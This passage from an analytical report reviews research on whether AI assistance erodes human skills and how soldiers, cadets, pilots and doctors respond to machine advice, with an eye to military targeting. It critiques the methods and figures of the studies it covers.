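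The pilots flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, with the autopilot off and no display showing them how to steer, they missed one of 48 assigned courses and five of 48 assigned altitudes. On autopilot, they missed no courses and one altitude. Only two of the 16 said they practised flying this way even sometimes. They had more trouble controlling speed, especially in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, but Casner and colleagues regarded the lapses in hand-flying as rustiness.

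The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 found their way to it. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the sequence without an error of this kind. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

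The researchers also disabled the fault warnings without telling the pilots, then made instruments fail. Almost all the pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but they often responded badly. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never checked the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the pilots who did check also strayed. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, all but one pilot flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

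This pattern fits older research. In 1971 a team led by Mengelkoch trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had held up, but their memory for procedures, sense of position and ability to recognise abnormal situations had all declined. The 747 pilots, however, were still flying more than 600 hours a year on average, which suggests that being present while a computer navigates does not exercise a pilot's navigation skills.

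Watching the computer navigate might exercise the skill if the pilots followed along closely. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated, and 5 percent of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the false airspeed readings. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots who stop monitoring lose the skill. Another explanation is that some people are simply less attentive, and so both drift off more and navigate worse. With 16 pilots, one test and no comparison group that had flown for years without automation, the study cannot show which explanation is right. Casner and colleagues also did not measure a decline directly, but inferred one from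 the fact that these pilots had all passed demanding tests of the same skills at the start of their careers.

Some pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included practice in dealing with puzzling instruments, but they handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspected that the training covered only a few familiar faults.

### Endoscopists in Poland

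The most cited medical study has a baseline, which the pilot study lacked. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software that draws a box around suspected growths on the screen raised this rate by about eight percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

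*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres began using the software at the end of 2021 for a trial in which its use depended on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had worked in the profession for an average of almost 28 years. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

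A fall of that size would matter to patients, but several things other than lost skill could have caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients before and after differed, the number of advanced growths found did not fall, and nobody recorded how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. The evidence that this kind of software helps is also mixed, and an earlier randomised trial in routine practice found no benefit.

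Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30 percent lower after the centres began using the software. The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study almost doubled. Nobody knows whether those patients were healthier in ways that age and sex do not capture.

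A change in the patients is a more plausible explanation for the drop in detection than the headline finding implies. In the months after the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the 28.4 percent they had found without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. But if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the rate would have dropped both with and without the software, as it did. The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could also be chance.

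The result for advanced growths is a weaker objection than it seems, because these growths tend to be larger and easier to see, so doctors who had become slightly less watchful might still find them while missing small ones. Most of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Part of the cause may be that the best performers had just had an unusually good three months, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

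If the effect is real, disuse is an unlikely cause. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, and the doctors still worked without the software on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software, and another in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from a machine. That would be Bainbridge's inattention, and it might wear off within weeks once doctors stop using the software. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell.

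### What happens when the chatbot goes away

Chatbot experiments have an advantage over the studies of pilots and doctors because researchers can randomly choose who gets the chatbot. Most of these experiments study people learning something new, so they apply more to a lieutenant in her first posting than to a major with 15 years in targeting.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known of these experiments, and a leading American science journal published it in 2025. The experiment took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Nearly 1,000 students practised problems in three groups. One group had only their notes and textbook. Another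 had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions that teachers had helped to write, and it gave hints without giving the answer. All the students then took an exam without any help.

| Group | Practice problems, compared with students without AI | Exam without AI, compared with students without AI |
|---|---|---|
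| GPT Base | 48 percent better | 17 percent worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127 percent better | About the same |

The students with GPT Base had used it as a "crutch", in the researchers' words. GPT Tutor's guardrails largely prevented the harm, but its students learned no more than the control group. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out that students who had practised alone matched the tutored students on the exam, although the tutored students had more than doubled their practice scores. The trial therefore doesn't quite prove that a well-designed system teaches, though people have cited it as proof. An army that looked only at practice scores would have chosen GPT Tutor for the wrong reason, and might well have been pleased with GPT Base.

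Adults show something similar. Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers and gave them 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half could use an assistant that would write the correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI, which they knew about in advance. The AI group averaged 50 percent, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check what an AI has written. The full paper, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, also reports that the assistant impaired conceptual understanding and the ability to read code.

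The engineers who didn't use the assistant made more mistakes, and Anthropic's researchers think the engineers learned by fixing them. The researchers also used screen recordings to group the AI users by how they had worked. Four engineers who let the assistant write all the code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24 percent and were the slowest. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 percent.

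Anthropic reasonably presents these patterns as a sign that AI need not reduce learning. But 65 percent is roughly what people scored without AI, so most of the successful users avoided a loss without gaining anything. Only two clearly beat the people who coded by hand. The engineers also chose their own way of working, and the curious ones might have done well regardless. They took the quiz minutes after the task, so their scores are weak evidence of what they remembered a month later.

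Other experiments found similar effects, but they have weaknesses too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI for the first 12 mathematics problems solved more of them and skipped fewer than a control group did. After the AI was removed, they solved fewer and skipped more than the control group. The paper's first experiment excluded participants who couldn't do basic fractions, but weak participants in the AI group could have used the AI to pass that check, which would have left the group weaker from the start. A second experiment was designed to address this problem. The extra skipping may matter more for officers than the extra errors, because an officer who gives up sooner on a hard problem is less likely to spend another ten minutes examining an old photograph.

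In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. People used the AI more when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse afterwards. People who struggle are more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not have caused all of the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the researchers associate with AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for the leading student contests. The researchers suspect that these contests, which forbid AI, select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

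The research closest to an intelligence analyst's work is on checking whether claims are true. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews a study in which people did better while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy before receiving its help did not measurably improve. Over several weeks, they became less accurate at judging new claims immediately after using the AI.

### Systems that taught people something

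People's skills sometimes grow when they use AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints gained 17 percent from one test to the next, and those without help gained less than 2 percent. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. An AI tutor helped them learn more without reducing how much of the textbook they read. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built a tutor into practice software that gave students problems until they got three in a row right. On a later test the gains were only marginally significant, and they came mostly on the kind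 of exercise the students had practised.

These systems were designed to teach students to solve problems themselves, whereas a targeting cell using Maven needs the answer, and learning is a by-product at best. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* does describe an experiment in decision support, in which an AI recommended exercises and explained its choice. Some people got a contrastive explanation, which compares the recommended option with an alternative and gives the reason for the difference. They did better on their own immediately afterwards than people who got an ordinary explanation. So a system can give advice and also leave its user a little better at the job, at least for choosing exercises and for a few minutes afterwards.

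All these teaching gains also come from problems with known solutions. A tutor can correct a student because somebody has already worked out the right answer.

### Cognitive surrender

Warnings about military AI now often use the term "cognitive surrender", borrowed from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use it to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were one's own. They distinguish this from handing a defined task to a tool such as a calculator, where the person still does the reasoning.

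In their three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. The classic example, which is not from their paper, is a bat and ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on others.

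In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with it got 71 percent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. They were nearly 12 points more confident than people working alone, although about half of the answers it offered were wrong.

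People with this deliberately bad assistant still got about 51 percent right, averaged over both kinds of puzzle, slightly more than people with no assistant. The harm from following a machine depends on how often it is wrong and how serious each error is, and an error in an air strike is far more serious than one in a puzzle.

Time pressure made everyone less accurate, including people who rarely opened the chatbot. In the last experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. Officers at a targeting desk rarely get feedback that quickly.

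Nobody tested the participants in the Wharton experiments before they used the chatbot and again after it was gone, so the results do not show whether they became worse at puzzles. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary for managers, warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may find their independent reasoning "gradually eroding through disuse". The Turkish exam makes this more plausible, but the Wharton experiments did not test it. They do show that people can fail to use an ability they still have. For someone approving a strike, that failure would be just as dangerous as losing the ability, though easier to reverse.

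### Patriot crews and destroyer bridges

In armed forces, this problem is older than machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are designed to shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. In late March, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. In early April, Patriots shot down an American Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot.

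The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had followed its procedures. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was working without some of its communications equipment. The inquiry also criticised the crew's training, which focused on recognising generic threats and did not prepare them to spot a false alarm.

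John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for many years and studied its crews after the losses. In an account published in 2017 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he blamed an uncritical trust in the system's automation. The Army had concluded that such a capable machine needed less expert people, so it had reduced the crews' training and experience. The training that remained was mostly drill, in which soldiers rehearsed the standard sequence until they could perform it quickly. They got little practice with ambiguous tracks on which the machine might be wrong. Hawley thought crews needed more training and experience, because supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one. Bainbridge had said much the same about chemical operators and pilots 20 years before the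 war.

Most Patriot crew members had never had the skill in question, so their case does not show skills fading. It is an unusually clear example of people never learning a task, because the Army had decided not to teach it. It is also a single case with several causes. Better-trained operators might have stopped one or both of the March 2003 engagements, but nobody can test that, and Hawley's judgement rests on expert knowledge of the system rather than a controlled comparison.

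People also bring up two collisions in 2017. On 17 June the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August the USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. In 2003 the Navy had replaced a months-long ship-handling course for new officers with training discs, which they worked through at sea between other duties. It later brought back some classroom teaching. Many of the crews based in Japan were also overworked and behind on their certifications.

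On the *McCain*, sailors using a touch screen to split the steering and the throttle between two consoles moved the steering to another station without realising it. The helmsman reported he had lost control, and the crew slowed one propeller but not the other, which turned the ship into the tanker's path. Some of the sailors on watch had come from another ship with different controls. American accident investigators blamed insufficient training and poor procedures, which they traced to the Navy's lack of oversight, and said the touch screen's design had made errors more likely. The Navy later decided to go back to mechanical throttles.

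Neither collision is good evidence that automation wears skill away. The *McCain*'s crew did not understand their console because nobody had taught them properly, not because years of letting a computer steer had made them rusty. The accidents do show that the Navy used technology to save on teaching and discovered the consequences 14 years later, roughly the time a new officer takes to become the captain of a ship.

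### What the 2026 warnings rest on

Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, argued that the Pentagon's hurried adoption of chatbots could weaken its people's ability to tell fact from fiction. It quoted Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, who wants users to remain able to criticise what an AI shows them. A former senior military official thought the military might be deploying the models so fast that safeguards for users were missing. He added that demand for new targets rises a couple of weeks into every war, when planners have worked through their first list.

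The article contains no measurement of soldiers' abilities. Its evidence comes from research on civilians, some of which it overstates. It reports that users in Shaw and Nave's Wharton research relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong answers and felt surer of themselves, which suggests that most did not know the answers were wrong. The difference matters to an armed force because obeying a machine known to be wrong is a problem of courage or pressure from above, while failing to notice the error is a problem of attention or skill.

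Its reporters found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. The former official, who had helped to deploy such systems in combat settings, did not know of any such programme either. The reporters may have missed one, especially since the military classifies much of its testing.

David Guthrie, in a 2026 essay on an Australian Army website, expects staff officers to become "validators rather than thinkers" as they move from analysing problems to approving what an AI has produced. They would lose what he calls the productive struggle of working a problem out. In the Anthropic trial, the engineers who ran into more errors learned more, which supports his point about struggle. But his claim about officers is a prediction, and his essay has no data on them.

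Emelia Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps measured how much a small cell could do with Maven, but not how well its members would work without it. Most organisations that adopt AI don't know how well their own staff would work without it either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes this to the tools used for measurement. An organisation's software records how much people use the skills they already have, such as how many reports they complete or targets they process, but hardly records whether they are gaining new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and for short periods.

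### From polyps to proportionality

How much of this applies to a decision to kill depends on which part of the decision we mean. An analyst searching satellite images for launchers looks for rare objects in many images while software draws boxes around the likely ones, much as the Polish doctors do. If the doctors really did become less watchful, analysts probably could too. We can't assume that high stakes would keep them alert, because a growth the doctors miss can kill the patient.

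Identifying a target resembles the problem the pilots had with the altimeter. If a database lists a site as a "military facility" but an image doesn't quite fit, an officer has to notice the conflict, look for a third source and decide which to believe. Almost all the pilots noticed the problem, but some never checked the other instruments, and many who did still made mistakes. Skills like these seem to fade sooner than manual ones, and targeting software takes over these same skills.

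None of the studies tests a skill much like judging proportionality, because they all score people against an answer key and proportionality has none. So nobody knows whether people get worse at judging it when a machine proposes the number. The skill may hold up better than navigation, because officers also exercise moral judgement at home and in the rest of their work, or it may fade faster, because they get so little feedback on it. The evidence from aviation and medicine doesn't favour either view.

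The studies also cover much shorter periods than Vallor's argument, which concerns the whole careers of officers who have never worked without AI. The Polish study lasted six months, the coding trial about an hour, and the puzzles a single sitting. The sharpest drops in controlled trials were among learners, which supports her worry about newcomers more than any worry about today's colonels. But a Turkish teenager who does worse in an exam after four sessions with a chatbot is in a very different situation from a captain who has used Maven for ten years. The captain would also have had courses, exercises, correction from superiors and perhaps combat experience.

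No armed force has published a comparison of its people's unaided judgement before and after it adopted AI. The closest thing is a test in which the 18th Airborne Corps scored human analysts to evaluate the Maven software. That score could serve as a baseline, but nobody has published a later score for analysts who have worked with Maven every day and were then tested without it. There is no published baseline for judgements about proportionality.

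## Do soldiers defer to machine advice, reject it or weigh it?

An officer can keep her skills but fail to use them when a machine gives her a recommendation. This is easier to study than the slow loss of skill, because experimenters only need to offer people advice and record how they respond. In the past few years, researchers have run such experiments with cadets in the United States, Australia and Belgium, and with military personnel in Israel. The results look contradictory. Some participants followed a machine about as readily as a person, some ignored it, and the Israeli participants were less willing to approve strikes when a machine had supplied the intelligence.

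Part of the confusion comes from how researchers count errors. If an officer thinks an aircraft is friendly and the software agrees, her next decision doesn't show whether she trusts the software. When they disagree, she shows automation bias if she was right but gives way. If she was wrong and keeps her answer, she may be averse to algorithms, or she may just be sure of herself. A fair error rate would leave out cases where person and machine agreed from the start, but the best-known study of cadets does not report one.

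### Two studies of the public

The work on soldiers builds on two studies of civilians, both published in 2024. In one, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people act as armed drone operators. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as enemy or ally, then had to say how a particular picture had been marked and whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random, and they could change their minds. Although the researchers had warned them that the robot might be wrong, participants usually gave way when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to not much more than half.

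This is alarming, but the task gave people little basis for disagreeing with the robot. The marks had disappeared by the time it gave its opinion, so participants had only a shaky memory to set against it. Listening was sensible for anyone who assumed the robot did better than chance, and nobody would knowingly field a targeting system that guessed.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues later reused the experiment with cadets and describe it in detail. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave its opinion, right or wrong at random, and participants could revise their answer.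 The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in training. In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to judge whether the adviser was right.

People were more likely to switch when they believed the adviser was well tested. Over-reliance was worst among people who knew a little about AI, while those with more background used the advice more sensibly. This resembles the pattern that the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger described for overconfidence. However, the survey included few people at the most knowledgeable end, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

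### The West Point figures

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9 percent. Both groups scored about 45 percent for algorithm aversion.

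These percentages are too low because they include trials in which the algorithm's advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Each cadet did five easy rounds, which makes 1,180, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so about 524 rounds should have included its advice. Kahn and colleagues report 516, which must therefore cover right and wrong advice together, in roughly equal shares. The cadets' 20 errors thus belong to about 258 trials, a rate of 8 percent. The same correction raises the civilians' rate to 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues' own regression, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

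The difference between the groups remains, and would probably widen if we left out the cases where the advice matched the participant's own answer. In the practice rounds, the cadets classified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. If they did as well in the easy test rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 200 times for the cadets and about 410 times for the civilians. The cadets then switched to the wrong answer in roughly 10 percent of these cases and the civilians in roughly 35 percent. These figures are estimates, because only the test had a time limit.

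The practice scores also suggest a simpler reason for the gap. Many civilians may have followed the algorithm because they couldn't do the task, whatever they thought of AI, since someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The cadets still made fewer errors after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

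The figure for aversion cannot be right. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 cadet trials as "rejecting correct advice", but the algorithm can have given correct advice in only about 258. Cadets were right three times out of four, so they cannot have rejected the right answer nine times out of ten. The 229 almost certainly include every trial in which a cadet already had the right answer, heard the algorithm agree, and kept that answer. Cadets may have actually disagreed with correct advice in about 60 trials, and the published counts do not show how they resolved those disagreements. The paper's claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups therefore has no good support. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

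A better sign of judgement is that the cadets changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they believed it was still in training (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them. The matched civilians switched equally often whatever the researchers had told them about testing. The cadets' response looks like calibrated trust, but they based that trust on what they had been told, and the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other. Trusting an adviser on that basis is reasonable only for soldiers whose briefings are accurate.

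The cadets volunteered in return for bonus points worth a tenth of a percent of a course grade, and 45 percent of those invited finished the survey. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, most of whom lived outside the United States. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the cadets' better results, but their study design can't establish this.

### Eighty-one Australians and an odd-shaped camera

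Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched twelve clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a person approaching soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, and decided whether to shoot. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres away and aimed with a mouse. The person, played by an actor, carried a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that draws boxes around objects and names them, and the researchers made some labels wrong. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

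In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report no statistically significant difference whether the labels were right, wrong or absent. After seeing no effect among 54 cadets who watched clear footage, they darkened and blurred the clips and got the same result with 27 others. They conclude that optimists and pessimists about such tools share an untested assumption that soldiers will pay attention to them.

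It is a useful challenge, but the blurred round was too small to be strong evidence. Its 27 cadets made about 160 decisions in each of the two sets of clips. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the fuller account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives the model's estimates for one set. For a person in uniform carrying a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label, 90 percent with a right one and 70 percent with no label. The 17-point gap between a wrong label and no label would matter a great deal on a battlefield, but with so few cadets, the researchers could not distinguish it from chance.

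The most troubling result has little to do with AI. In one set of clips, the cadets would usually have shot a man carrying an oddly shaped camera. In clear footage, their estimated chance of deciding correctly was 94 percent when he carried a rifle but 32 percent when he carried the camera. In blurred footage, the figure for the camera fell to 20 percent. A correct label from the AI did not reliably prevent this mistake.

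Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe a tendency to hesitate before firing. For the clear footage, they report 96 percent for decisions to withhold fire and 69 percent for decisions to shoot, which they read as the cadets' accuracy when each was the right choice. That reading conflicts with their own model. The figures make more sense if 96 percent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right but only 69 percent of their shots were. In that case, the cadets did not hesitate enough, since about three in ten of their shots were wrong.

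The cadets had reasons to disregard the labels. The researchers had told them that labels could be wrong, and many said that after they spotted one mistake they no longer believed the system even when it was right. Most were also sure of their own decisions. They were confident in their wrong decisions almost as often as in their right ones, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear. Afterwards, they tended to say that a label had helped if it agreed with them and had hindered if it didn't, so a cadet who was wrong could see a correct label as a hindrance.

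### A replica targeting system in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared online in July, is by far the largest study of military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, and his colleagues Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler closely replicated a real decision-support system for targeting, including its interface. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used the replica to decide whether to approve strikes.

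Shereshevsky (2026) reports, in his own summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the strike threatened many civilians, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky thinks legal scholars have so often repeated the claim that commanders rubber-stamp machine output that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also thinks they have overlooked research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

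The researchers call what they found algorithmic aversion. The term suggests that the participants made an error, which isn't obvious. An officer who turns down a proposal to bomb a building full of civilians may be deciding well. The gap shows that the source of the intelligence affected people's decisions, but perhaps those who read a human officer's report were too trusting. The gap also doesn't show how often participants approved strikes overall. If, to invent some numbers, they approved nine out of ten strikes on a colleague's word and eight out of ten on the machine's, the study would find aversion to the machine even though participants approved most strikes in both cases.

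In one of the experiments, participants received more detail about the basis for the recommendation, and the gap disappeared. Such explanations also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A commenter there, who apparently had the paper, says the explanation consisted of three pieces of source data. The commenter also lists traits associated with more approvals, including being male, being politically conservative and wanting revenge on the enemy.

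Seeing the intercepted call or photograph behind a recommendation might help an officer by giving them something to check, as the Australian cadets had. But an explanation can also make a bad recommendation look more credible. Approval could rise in either case, so the way to tell them apart is to test whether people who see the reasons become more likely to turn down bad targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of explanation, both simplistic and mentally taxing ones, made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The Israeli result is good evidence that officers' reluctance to rely on a system is partly reluctance to act on information they can't see, but weaker evidence that explanations improve their judgement.

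### Advice about what is right

Two groups of researchers have studied what cadets do with a machine's advice on moral questions, which have no answer key.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study of 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, who spent three months in a command-and-control exercise. They worked with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and letting all the soldiers die to the reverse. More civilian deaths meant fewer deaths overall. The cadets chose once on their own, again after the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, and a third time after it advised them to minimise civilian deaths.

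Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the first piece of advice, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended where they had started. Overall, the cadets finished slightly more protective of civilians than they began, and only one finished less protective.

The cadets' explanations suggest that they did not simply adopt whatever view they heard last. Hardly any wrote that they were just following the assistant. After the first advice, 49 percent of the explanations mentioned keeping total deaths down, and after the second, 57 percent mentioned protecting civilians. One cadet stopped partway towards the option that killed only civilians, because choosing it "would make me a monster". Some scorned their adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another,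 who had a human adviser, wrote, "He's an idiot."

The study had no comparison group that answered three times without any advice. People who face the same question three times within minutes may assume that someone wants them to reconsider. Every cadet also got the two recommendations in the same order, so the move back towards civilians could be the effect of the second recommendation or a return to the cadets' original view. The near-identical responses to the robot and the person don't prove that the two are equally persuasive, because with groups of 41 and 21, a true difference of 25 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Everyone also received the advice in writing, which probably made the robot and the person more alike than they had been during the exercise.

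A team at Belgium's Royal Military Academy found that an AI's aggressive or conservative leaning can influence its users' decisions in morally difficult cases. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might die. They had an aggressive AI in some blocks of trials, a conservative one in others and none in the rest. The cadets said they felt less responsible when either AI was advising them, but in difficult cases an indirect measure of their sense of control rose. These two findings are hard to reconcile. The cadets' ratings of their own responsibility may reflect what they thought they could be blamed for more than what they felt when they pressed the button.

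Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers a similar task but varied the time limit. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation, and saw a picture of the outcome after each decision. They attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of cases where it clearly wasn't, and 60 percent of hard cases.

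Salatino and colleagues expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI and decide differently as a result, but they report no such effect. The only influence on attacks they report is the type of case. People's sense of responsibility did change. On a scale from −100 to 100, it averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and it fell from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. The drop was clearer in the hard cases. These are small shifts near the top of the scale. They fit the worry that soldiers who share a decision with a machine will come to feel less accountable for it, but in this experiment the people who felt slightly less responsible did not act measurably worse.

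### Why the results differ

The tasks differ in whether participants could check the advice for themselves, and that difference largely explains the results.

| Study | Who took part | Could they check the advice? | What the advice did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | No, the marks had gone | People mostly gave way, and accuracy fell |
| Kahn and colleagues, easy rounds | 236 US cadets, 702 civilians | Yes, if they had learned the features | Wrong advice won in about 8 percent of trials for cadets and 18 percent for civilians |
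| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Yes, by looking | No detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Partly, once they saw the sources | Fewer approvals than for human intelligence, until people saw the sources |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | 62 US cadets | There was no fact to check | 48 percent changed their choice |
| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Belgian cadets | Not in the hard cases | Hard decisions changed with the AI's leaning |
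| Salatino and colleagues | 36 Belgian cadets and officers | Not in the hard cases | No reported effect on attacks, slightly less felt responsibility |

People who could see the evidence mostly relied on it. When they had only a fading memory or faced a hard moral trade-off, advice usually swayed them. This is generally sensible, since advice is most useful to people who don't know the answer, but it is worrying for targeting. An officer approving a name on a list cannot look at the man and see whether he is a fighter. Advice also changed the cadets' answers on questions like how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

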